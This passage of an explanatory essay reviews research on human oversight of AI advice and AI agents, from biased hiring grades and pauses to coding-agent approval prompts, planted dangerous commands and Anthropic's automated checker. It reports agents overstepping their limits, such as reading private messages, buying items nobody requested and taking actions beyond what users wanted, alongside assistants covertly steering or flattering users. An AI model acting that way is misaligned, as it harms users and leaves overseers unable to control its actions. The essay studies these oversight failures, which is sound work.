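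In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla how it had developed its Autopilot fix, including how it had studied drivers' behaviour. Philip Koopman, an automated-driving researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with. NHTSA's request was sensible whether or not he was right, because a carmaker can add reminders without checking whether drivers respond by looking at the road.

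NHTSA is investigating a problem in Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that better reminders would not solve. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) describes nine crashes in fog, glare or similar conditions in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly because the cameras were not detecting hazards. Tesla told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of them. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that in a separate investigation into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, many drivers said they had received no warning. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. But a driver who has learned to wait for an alert is least prepared when the software makes an error it does not detect.

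### What the crash figures can show

Carmakers argue that drivers using these systems crash less. Tesla publishes figures showing that its cars crash less often per mile with Autopilot on than off. The comparison is misleading if drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where all cars crash less often per mile.

Invented figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose all cars, assisted or not, crash once per four million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on motorways but only 30% of their unassisted miles, they will have about 0.33 crashes per million assisted miles and 0.78 per million unassisted miles. The system would appear to cut the crash rate by more than half even though it made no difference. Weather and the driver's age could distort the comparison in the same way.

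Even a fair comparison between assisted and unassisted driving would not isolate the effect of monitoring. The automation might prevent crashes by braking promptly while the reminders add nothing, or it might be dangerous without the reminders and safe with them. To find out, researchers need to compare drivers who use the same automation under different monitoring.

Regulators have had trouble getting such evidence. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the group drafting the amendments replied that each new series added permitted uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The meeting's chair invited delegations to send safety data. ETSC complains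 that the EU has no central agency to monitor these crashes, whereas American rules require carmakers to report them to NHTSA.

A carmaker could provide much better evidence by sending an update with stricter monitoring to a randomly chosen half of its cars first and to the rest a few months later. If two million cars took part and each drove 2,000 assisted miles before the second group got the update, each half would cover two billion miles. At one crash per four million miles, the cars with the old monitoring would have about 500 crashes. If stricter monitoring prevented a fifth of them, the other half would have about 400, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

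## Experiments that make reviewers spend more effort

Researchers have run small randomised trials of the kind carmakers could run. They give people a computer's advice, some of it deliberately wrong, change one thing about how people review it, and count the mistakes reviewers miss. Field records, such as Hologic's reading times, rarely allow this kind of test.

### Overseers who followed fair and biased advice alike

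The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested reviewers who were not required to do any extra checking. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

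About a third of the professionals chose without help, and the rest saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" system used both and graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The researchers told people which system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

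People followed the two systems about equally despite the warning. Professionals who chose alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair system, and with the generic system they favoured men. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, rejects automation bias as the explanation for this result, because the professionals often ignored the advice. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. They departed from the advice partly to suit their own preferences, such as Germans' preference for other Germans.

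An employer who looked only at the override rate would have thought this review vigorous. The overseers could reject the system's advice, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires, and they did so constantly, but not to remove the bias. They also had little financial reason to remove it, because the generic system predicted performance better, with an accuracy of about 91% to 92% in the researchers' checks, compared with about 85% for the fair one. In interviews, 13 of the participants tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers such guidance, as well as data on their own biases.

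### Written reasons and easier checks

If a system explains its advice, a reviewer should in principle be able to spot a bad explanation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this with 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts. The evaluators screened 48 proposals that entrepreneurs had submitted to MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

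Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. They followed the model's recommendations to fail a proposal on a subjective criterion 12 percentage points more often when those recommendations came with reasons. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

Following advice more often improves decisions only if the advice is right. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on 3,002 decisions from the experiment, reports that both groups with AI outperformed people working alone, but that adding reasons brought no further gain. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), a newer version of the paper reports that only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The written reasons made evaluators reject more proposals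 that an expert panel thought should advance.

The versions differ on whether explained advice still beats working alone, but neither shows a benefit from the explanation itself. A language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong recommendation as easily as for a right one, and the justification need not reflect how the model reached its answer. Reading it may therefore make evaluators more persuaded without giving them more evidence. In mouse-tracking data, evaluators who clicked more on the model's objective reasons for failure overrode them more often. This is somewhat encouraging, but people who already doubted a recommendation would also have clicked more, so the clicking may not have caused the overrides.

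Some explanations change how often people disagree with a recommendation without improving their judgement. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender rather than factors relevant to the task. Those extra overrides were no more accurate.

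Explanations seem to work better when they make checking easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, and people accepted its answer. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues later found, across five studies with 731 people, that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. By this standard, "Monthly income of €900, from the payslip on page 3" would help a loan officer much more than "weak financial profile". The officer could open page 3 and see, for example, that the payslip covers only half a month.

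### Ten-second pauses

A pause is the simplest way to make reviewers take more time. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested pauses on people who each answered 30 school science questions with help from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time.

1. The person chose one of two answers.
2. The AI gave its own answer and a confidence level.
3. The person made a final choice.
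4. The researchers revealed the right answer, and the person rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

In one group, anyone whose last trust rating was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's next answer before making a final choice. People in this group accepted wrong advice less often when their trust was high, and their final answers were more accurate than those of people who had no pause. Each group had only 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

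The study targeted high trust because of results from an earlier part, in which 20 medical doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. When their trust in the AI was high, the doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own first answer, compared with 8% at other times. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, up from 40%. A rule that makes reviewers generally more suspicious could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong decisions but reject more correct ones.

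A ten-second pause on each of 10,000 outputs would add only about 28 hours. But Srinivasan and Thomason used the pause only at moments of high trust, and another of their experiments suggests that this targeting matters. In that experiment, the AI listed reasons it might be wrong, which helped people whose trust was high. The benefit shrank when it listed such reasons for every question, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than those who saw no reasons. A law would probably require a pause for every case, which their pause experiment did not test.

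An employer would also struggle to copy the targeting. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behavior but could not do so accurately, so they asked people to rate their trust instead. Employees who noticed that a rating of 9 brought a delay could start answering 8.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Everyone in that study committed to an answer before the AI gave one. Answering first is a common form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They reasoned that people mostly decide by mental shortcuts, so an explanation does little for someone who doesn't stop to analyse it.

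In one experiment, 199 participants chose how to change a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's advice, and others had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its review software by asking staff what they liked might choose a less effective one.

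The method does not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. One plausible reason is that a first judgement protects people only if they have good reason to trust it. People can check a sum they have worked out, but they have little way to check a forecast of violence, so the AI's recommendation may remain persuasive.

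A study by the AI company Anthropic supports the same conclusion. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports that 50 professional analysts advised a fictional farmers' cooperative and made four choices between well-argued options. Anthropic had secretly set each analyst's assistant to favour one side. The analysts chose that side 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% without the assistant's influence. Those who already held a view abandoned it in 60% of cases where the assistant disagreed. Both options were reasonable, so changing sides was not necessarily a mistake, but having an opinion beforehand gave limited protection against its influence.

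Forming a view before seeing the AI's advice may matter more for people with little expertise. In a skin diagnosis study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care doctors and laypeople judged photographs of skin lesions with different kinds of AI help (DHInsights, 2026). According to VietNamNet's *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh nhưng không thay thế*, people who saw the AI's explanation before forming their own view relied on it more. Laypeople also became more confident in wrong answers when a language model explained them. Wrong advice influenced doctors less, perhaps because they usually form a view before consulting the AI. But doctors also know more about skin and did a harder task, so comparing the two groups doesn't show how much deciding first matters.

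Requiring reviewers to make their own judgement first is useful even where it doesn't improve decisions. An employer can compare the reviewer's judgement with the system's, as the Dutch authority proposed, and can also see who changed their mind and whether the change was right.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested another requirement, that people respond in writing to a warning. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them manipulatively, for instance by flattering them or promoting a brand. Without any intervention, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other rates. The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that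 writing helped, though it was too small to show that writing did harm.

### Higher stakes and longer decisions

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested whether people review more carefully when a mistake matters more. In the experiment, 52 online participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of cartoon-like creatures. They judged 40 images alone, then again with an AI's advice, which was wrong for 12 of the images.

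| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 28 |
| Promised bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed to keep all of it | 75% | 90% |
| Description of the disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment |
| Correct first answers kept when the AI was wrong (median) | 42% | 33% |

When the AI helped them, people in the high-stakes group spent longer on each decision, by a little under half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.44). But they were no more accurate overall, and they gave more wrong answers on the images where the AI was wrong, a small to medium effect (*r* = 0.27). The difference in the last row of the table fell just short of statistical significance.

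Johnson concludes that under high stakes people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought, but the estimates suggest that thinking longer seems to have stopped helping rather than done harm. In the low-stakes group, each additional standard deviation of time roughly tripled the odds that someone would keep a correct first answer. In the high-stakes group the corresponding ratio was about 0.99 (3.09 × 0.32), so extra time had almost no relation to the outcome.

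This still weakens the case for any rule that sets a minimum time. The high-stakes group would have looked more careful in a time log, but it caught fewer of the AI's errors. The Indianapolis laboratory's results suggested the opposite, since its readers missed fewer abnormal slides when they worked more slowly. Those readers could use the extra minutes to look at more cells. Johnson's participants had the AI's verdict in front of them and no new evidence to look for, so they may have spent the time worrying about being wrong. If so, a minimum time is most useful when the reviewer can seek more evidence, for example by opening a file or calling someone.

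### Paying reviewers, and giving them a better machine

Bonuses for good results can reduce scrutiny. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School asked people to act as loan officers, using an AI to help review real applications for $10,000 loans. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) reports that participants often chose not to see why the AI had rated one applicant as riskier than another, although the explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part. They skipped explanations more often when their bonus depended on repayment. An officer paid this way profits from an accurate prediction even if it relies on race, and may prefer not to find out whether it does.

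Penalties for mistakes have a more encouraging but limited effect. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments in which participants answered questions about small details in films, and an AI almost always got these questions wrong. Participants who worked alone were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for those who could consult the AI. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of questions without access to the AI and 6% with it. When researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants became more cautious, but the effect of the bad advice remained. The rewards and penalties were small, so larger penalties might do more, although Johnson's result gives reason to doubt it.

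The quality of the AI also changes how hard people work. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (discussed in HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. He knew this ability from a test, but it was not obvious from the CVs. Recruiters with a more accurate AI spent less time on each application, followed the AI more automatically and made less accurate assessments than recruiters with a less accurate one. The less accurate AI apparently kept people alert enough to make up for its extra errors.

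Bastani and Cachon's model, which Knowledge at Wharton describes, predicts this behaviour. An AI that is right 99.9% of the time will usually still do better with an inattentive reviewer than a mediocre AI will with an alert one, so this is not a reason to buy worse systems. But an organisation that upgrades its system can't assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

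Even reviewers who keep trying miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

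Unlike the vigilance decrement, the prevalence effect can appear however long a person has been working, because it depends on how often there is something to find. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the effect occurs because people who rarely find anything stop searching each picture sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

Professionals also seem to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The training and images were the same, so the rarity of cancer in ordinary work probably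 explains much of the difference, although readers may also try harder in a test session.

Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which compounds the problem of incentives. Suppose a company improves its software so that 0.3% of outputs are wrong instead of 3%, and reviewers' catch rate falls from 60% to 40% as a result. Of 10,000 outputs, 18 errors now get through instead of 120. That is still a large improvement, but reviewers correct only 12 errors instead of 180.

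### Fake weapons in real luggage

A screener may look at hundreds of thousands of bags without seeing a bomb. As a partial remedy, many airports use software called threat image projection to show screeners images of threats more often.

1. The software keeps a library of X-ray images of guns, knives and explosives.
2. At unpredictable moments it merges one of them into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag.
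3. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. The software reveals that the threat was fictional and removes it, and the screener checks the real bag again.
4. If the screener lets the bag through, a message reports the miss.
5. The software records the result, which supervisors can use for training and assessment.

Airport screening software can insert fictional threats among the bags a screener examines. These seeded errors raise the number of threats the screener sees, which should weaken the prevalence effect, and they let the airport measure the screener's catch rate. Suppose a screener examines 1,000 bags a shift and the software inserts a threat into one in 50. After 20 shifts the screener has seen 400 fictional threats. A screener who caught 320 of them has a catch rate of 80%, give or take about four percentage points. Without the insertions, there might not be a single weapon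 in those 20 shifts, and the airport couldn't calculate a catch rate.

A seeded error shows whether the reviewer noticed a known mistake, which a time log can't show, so fast experts score well and slow, inattentive readers score badly. It would also have ranked Johnson's two groups correctly, since the researcher knew which advice was wrong. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that screeners with AI help, including experts, are often less accurate than the AI alone. An airport needs to know whether this is true of its own staff, and it can test this by showing the same images to detection software.

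However, a high catch rate on planted images does not guarantee safety. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the agency running the checkpoints already used planted images. Some testers hid items on their bodies, where inserting images into X-rays of bags doesn't help. Planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error planted. A low catch rate also doesn't identify the cause, since the screener might be tired, badly trained or looking at a poor image.

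An insurer or a lender could use the same method for mistakes of fact. An insurer might place another patient's test result in a file and see whether the doctor notices before approving the denial. The software would then have to intercept the case so that no real patient received a false letter. Errors of judgement are harder to plant because people may disagree about the right answer, but pairs of cases could test for bias. In a setting like the Joint Research Centre's, an employer could show overseers two applications, weeks apart, that differ only in the applicant's gender, along with the AI's usual grades. It could then check whether the overseers correct the difference in grades or copy it.

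### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Most of this evidence comes from short tasks with participants who don't do the job in practice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Twenty used novices. The interventions helped in seven studies, made things worse in five and had no clear effect in six. The studies tested different things, so this count is not an average effect, but it gives little reason to assume that any particular demand on reviewers will work.

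Online volunteers differ from caseworkers in what they know and what they risk. A volunteer who rejects an AI's advice may lose a few pence, while a Polish employment adviser who does the same could get into trouble with a manager. Experiments usually remove that pressure, so we can learn much more from them about attention than about the effect of authority. Volunteers also have no backlog, whereas a reviewer with 200 cases waiting may find ways to shorten any step a rule adds.

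Researchers usually need a known right answer to count mistakes. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that past research concentrated on fields with clear standards, such as medicine and programming, and that overreliance is harder to detect in matters such as ethical judgement. Many official decisions present the same difficulty. A researcher can determine whether a school science answer is right, but not whether a particular job seeker deserved a place on a training course. The only benchmark for the Harvard evaluators was an expert panel's opinion, and experts can also overlook an unconventional idea.

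The simulated AI in these experiments also made far more errors than most working systems would. Srinivasan and Thomason's was wrong 29% of the time and Johnson's 30%. If the prevalence effect holds for AI advice, people in these studies were better at catching errors than they would be with a system that is wrong once in several hundred cases. With such a system, a pause or a first judgement might help less, because reviewers would have learned that there is usually nothing to find, or more, because they would be less attentive to begin with.

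Very few of these studies last long enough to show whether reviewers keep up the extra effort. The mammography study ran for nine months with working radiologists, but it tested the effect of cancer's rarity, not a way to increase effort. Drivers learned within a month to answer Tesla's reminders by nudging the wheel. Reviewers who must record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice might likewise learn to type "approve" every time and think afterwards, if at all. An hour-long experiment would probably end before that happened.

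## People approving the actions and code of AI agents

In most of those experiments, a person received a computer's advice and then made the decision. Someone supervising an AI agent instead decides whether to approve the agent's actions. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages. It may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, pausing at some of them for the user's approval. This requirement usually comes from the software's maker or an employer, not a legislature. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 prompt users to approve actions while the agent works.

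### What the user sees

Coding agents, the most common kind, ask for permission in roughly this way.

1. The model proposes an action, such as deleting a file or running a program.
2. The software around the model, called the harness, compares the action with its own rules and the user's settings. It then allows the action, blocks it or holds it for approval.
3. If the harness holds the action, the user sees the proposed command or file change. The user can usually allow it once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse.
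4. The harness carries out an approved action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required approval for every command and file change by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

An approval prompt generally shows the command and leaves the user to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked it to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a string of chained commands that many people would struggle to read. Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. A forced pause or a workload cap would give the user more time to look at the prompt but no more information.

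### Why users approve 97% of prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. The company gave both figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. It argued that people who see too many prompts stop paying attention (approval fatigue).

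Anthropic acknowledges that most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate, like a low override rate, is weak evidence of careless review. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that the same people can be demanding, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they have spotted a danger.

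Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no damage. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

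The testers worked in a test environment, and developers might be more careful with their own files. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often subtler. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers can use its agents for longer tasks if they don't have to keep answering prompts. Even so, the testers missed six out of seven obvious dangers, so it is hard to call their review substantive.

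Developers give several reasons for approving without much thought. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose, which was to work faster. A third, with three hours to deliver something, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

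Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. People may be less careful than they report. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain more control over the computer, so some of the quick approvals may be sensible.

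Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Software that learns from a tired user's clicks could start approving actions that the user would have refused when less tired.

### When users switch approval off

Some users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

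Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, such as an erased drive or lost personal documents. The rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the software approved actions automatically, typically after the user switched approval off. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports fell into both groups.

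The most common failure of review in these reports was that nobody reviewed the action. Better prompts would not directly help people who never see them, though they might persuade some users to leave approval on. The reports can't show how risky it is to turn approval off, because nobody counted the sessions in which users did so and nothing went wrong. People who carelessly approved an action despite a clear warning may also be less willing to describe the incident in public.

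### Approving actions the user never requested

Even a user who reads every prompt may approve more than the task needs. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

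One group approved or refused each action. For another, a model screened the actions first, allowing eight necessary actions and referring the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the user. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model screened first | Set own rules |
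|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved, of those shown | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreaching actions that went ahead, of all seven | 40% | 46% | 60% |

People who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection, mostly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted. Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

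The comparison of approval rates among the actions people saw (40%, 46% and 67%) was exploratory. It is also uneven, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. The people left to answer those prompts were probably more willing to approve, which would raise the 67% figure. This selection can't explain the whole gap, since 60% of all overreaching actions still went ahead in the group with rules.

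Yan had planned to compare how much overreach each arrangement blocked. After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action, and this difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the screened group was not significant after the correction. Yan initially assigned people at random but later recruited more for the rules group alone. The original random sample showed a similar pattern, although only 16 of its members had set rules.

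Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. At least 84% of the people asked in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have welcomed the help. More worryingly, about a third of those who approved each action let the assistant read their private messages. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so a company that relied on user satisfaction would not have noticed the weaker protection.

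### Showing the consequences of an action

A user may also approve a harmful action because the harm depends on earlier steps that the approval prompt doesn't show. Suppose someone asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

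In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested four ways of presenting approval requests from AI agents. Each of 80 volunteers used one of the four to make 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
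| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display would show that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices and was about to send it to the auditor. It would quote the user's original restriction, but the user would have to notice the conflict.

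Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per display the benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, the new display did about 8 percentage points better than the log, but the data are compatible with anything from 20 points better to 4 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

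Better information takes longer to read. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on them with the short description and 55 minutes with the last display. Real users would see far fewer dangerous requests than these volunteers did, so they would probably miss a larger share of them.

### More code than people can read

Permission prompts cover what an agent does while it works. Someone may also need to review the code it produces, and there is now much more of it. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

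Suppose that an engineer in 2024 spent the whole day writing code, and that reading code takes a tenth as long as writing it by hand. If the engineer's agents now produce 45 times as much code, reading one day's output would take 45 ÷ 10 = 4.5 days. An engineer who did nothing but review code would be able to read about 22% of it.

The one-tenth ratio of reading time to writing time is an assumption. Engineers in 2024 also spent time in meetings and on other work. If they wrote code for only half the day, a day's generated code would still take 2.25 days to read. Some of that code may be repetitive and quick to check, but to read all of it in a day, one engineer would have to read 45 times as fast as engineers wrote in 2024, or about 22 times as fast if writing took half the day.

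Google DeepMind reported in the same month, according to Decrypt, that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because Anthropic counted who wrote the code, while DeepMind counted whether a person took part. Taking part doesn't necessarily involve review, since an engineer can steer a change by giving the agent a new instruction halfway through without reading the resulting code.

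### Using less human attention

Companies can ask for approval less often and save people's attention for actions that could do serious harm, but Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that this helps. When a model screened the agent's actions first, people answered 10 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved a slightly higher share of the overreaching actions. A session of 18 prompts is probably too short for fatigue to matter much, so fewer prompts could still help someone who would otherwise see hundreds. The software also has to select the right actions, because the user never sees a dangerous one that it wrongly treats as routine.

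Another option is for the user to approve a whole plan at the start. This makes better use of what the user knows, since a plan describes a goal and a method in ordinary language, but the agent meets problems the plan did not cover. In the invoice example, the user could have approved a good plan to send the totals. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants in an earlier study preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the final result, since an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows.

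A review at the end works better if the user can still undo everything. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. Agents that could inspect their own changes noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects. In the other three, the damage would reach the user's real files unless the user spotted it in the final review. The user must still give permission before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak.

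To address this, Anthropic has another model do most of the checking. Its auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans since August 2026, allows routine actions and sends riskier ones to a model that decides whether to block them. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over. This checker blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. The testers blocked only six of the commands it let through, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943.

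The checker does worse with less obvious dangers. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the checker missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic had accepted some of these misses to avoid false alarms. A quick first check missed 6.6% of the actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second check cut the false alarms to 0.4% but let more of the dangerous actions through.

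In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that people are indispensable because only users know what they meant and how much risk they accept. The experiment with testers did not measure that advantage, because recognising the dangerous commands required no private knowledge. It may therefore make sense to let software look for danger and ask the user only when the instructions are unclear. Anthropic itself says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

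A company could have people review a random sample of its agents' code changes. Suppose a team's agents produce 2,000 changes a week, 20 of them seriously faulty, and reviewers read 200. They will see about two of the faulty changes and miss about 18 that fall outside the sample. Sampling is a poor way to prevent individual failures, but it can show whether the agents' error rate is rising. The team could also plant known faults in the sample to measure how many its reviewers catch.

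### Claims of human control

These results make it harder to believe a company that says humans oversee its agents. David Manheim, who studies AI risk, has argued that oversight is often absent even where it is possible, and that companies should explain in detail how theirs works. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control prevents a failure before or while a system runs, which is what a permission prompt attempts. Oversight mostly means setting policy or detecting and correcting failures afterwards, for example by reading the agent's log the next morning.

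Manheim and Homewood argue that a person who merely approves a predetermined result provides "a veneer of human oversight". Human approval is real control only if the designers built the system to respect the person's judgement and the person understands the system well enough to judge in time. They want organisations to document how they supervise a system, what that supervision is meant to achieve and where it fails.

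A company could meet this demand with more paperwork, just as it can meet a review requirement with more signatures, but the documents would be more useful if they included measurements. A company that relies on users to approve each action could publish the share of planted dangerous commands that users refuse, as Anthropic did. Customers would learn far more from a figure like 13.6% than from the phrase "human in the loop".

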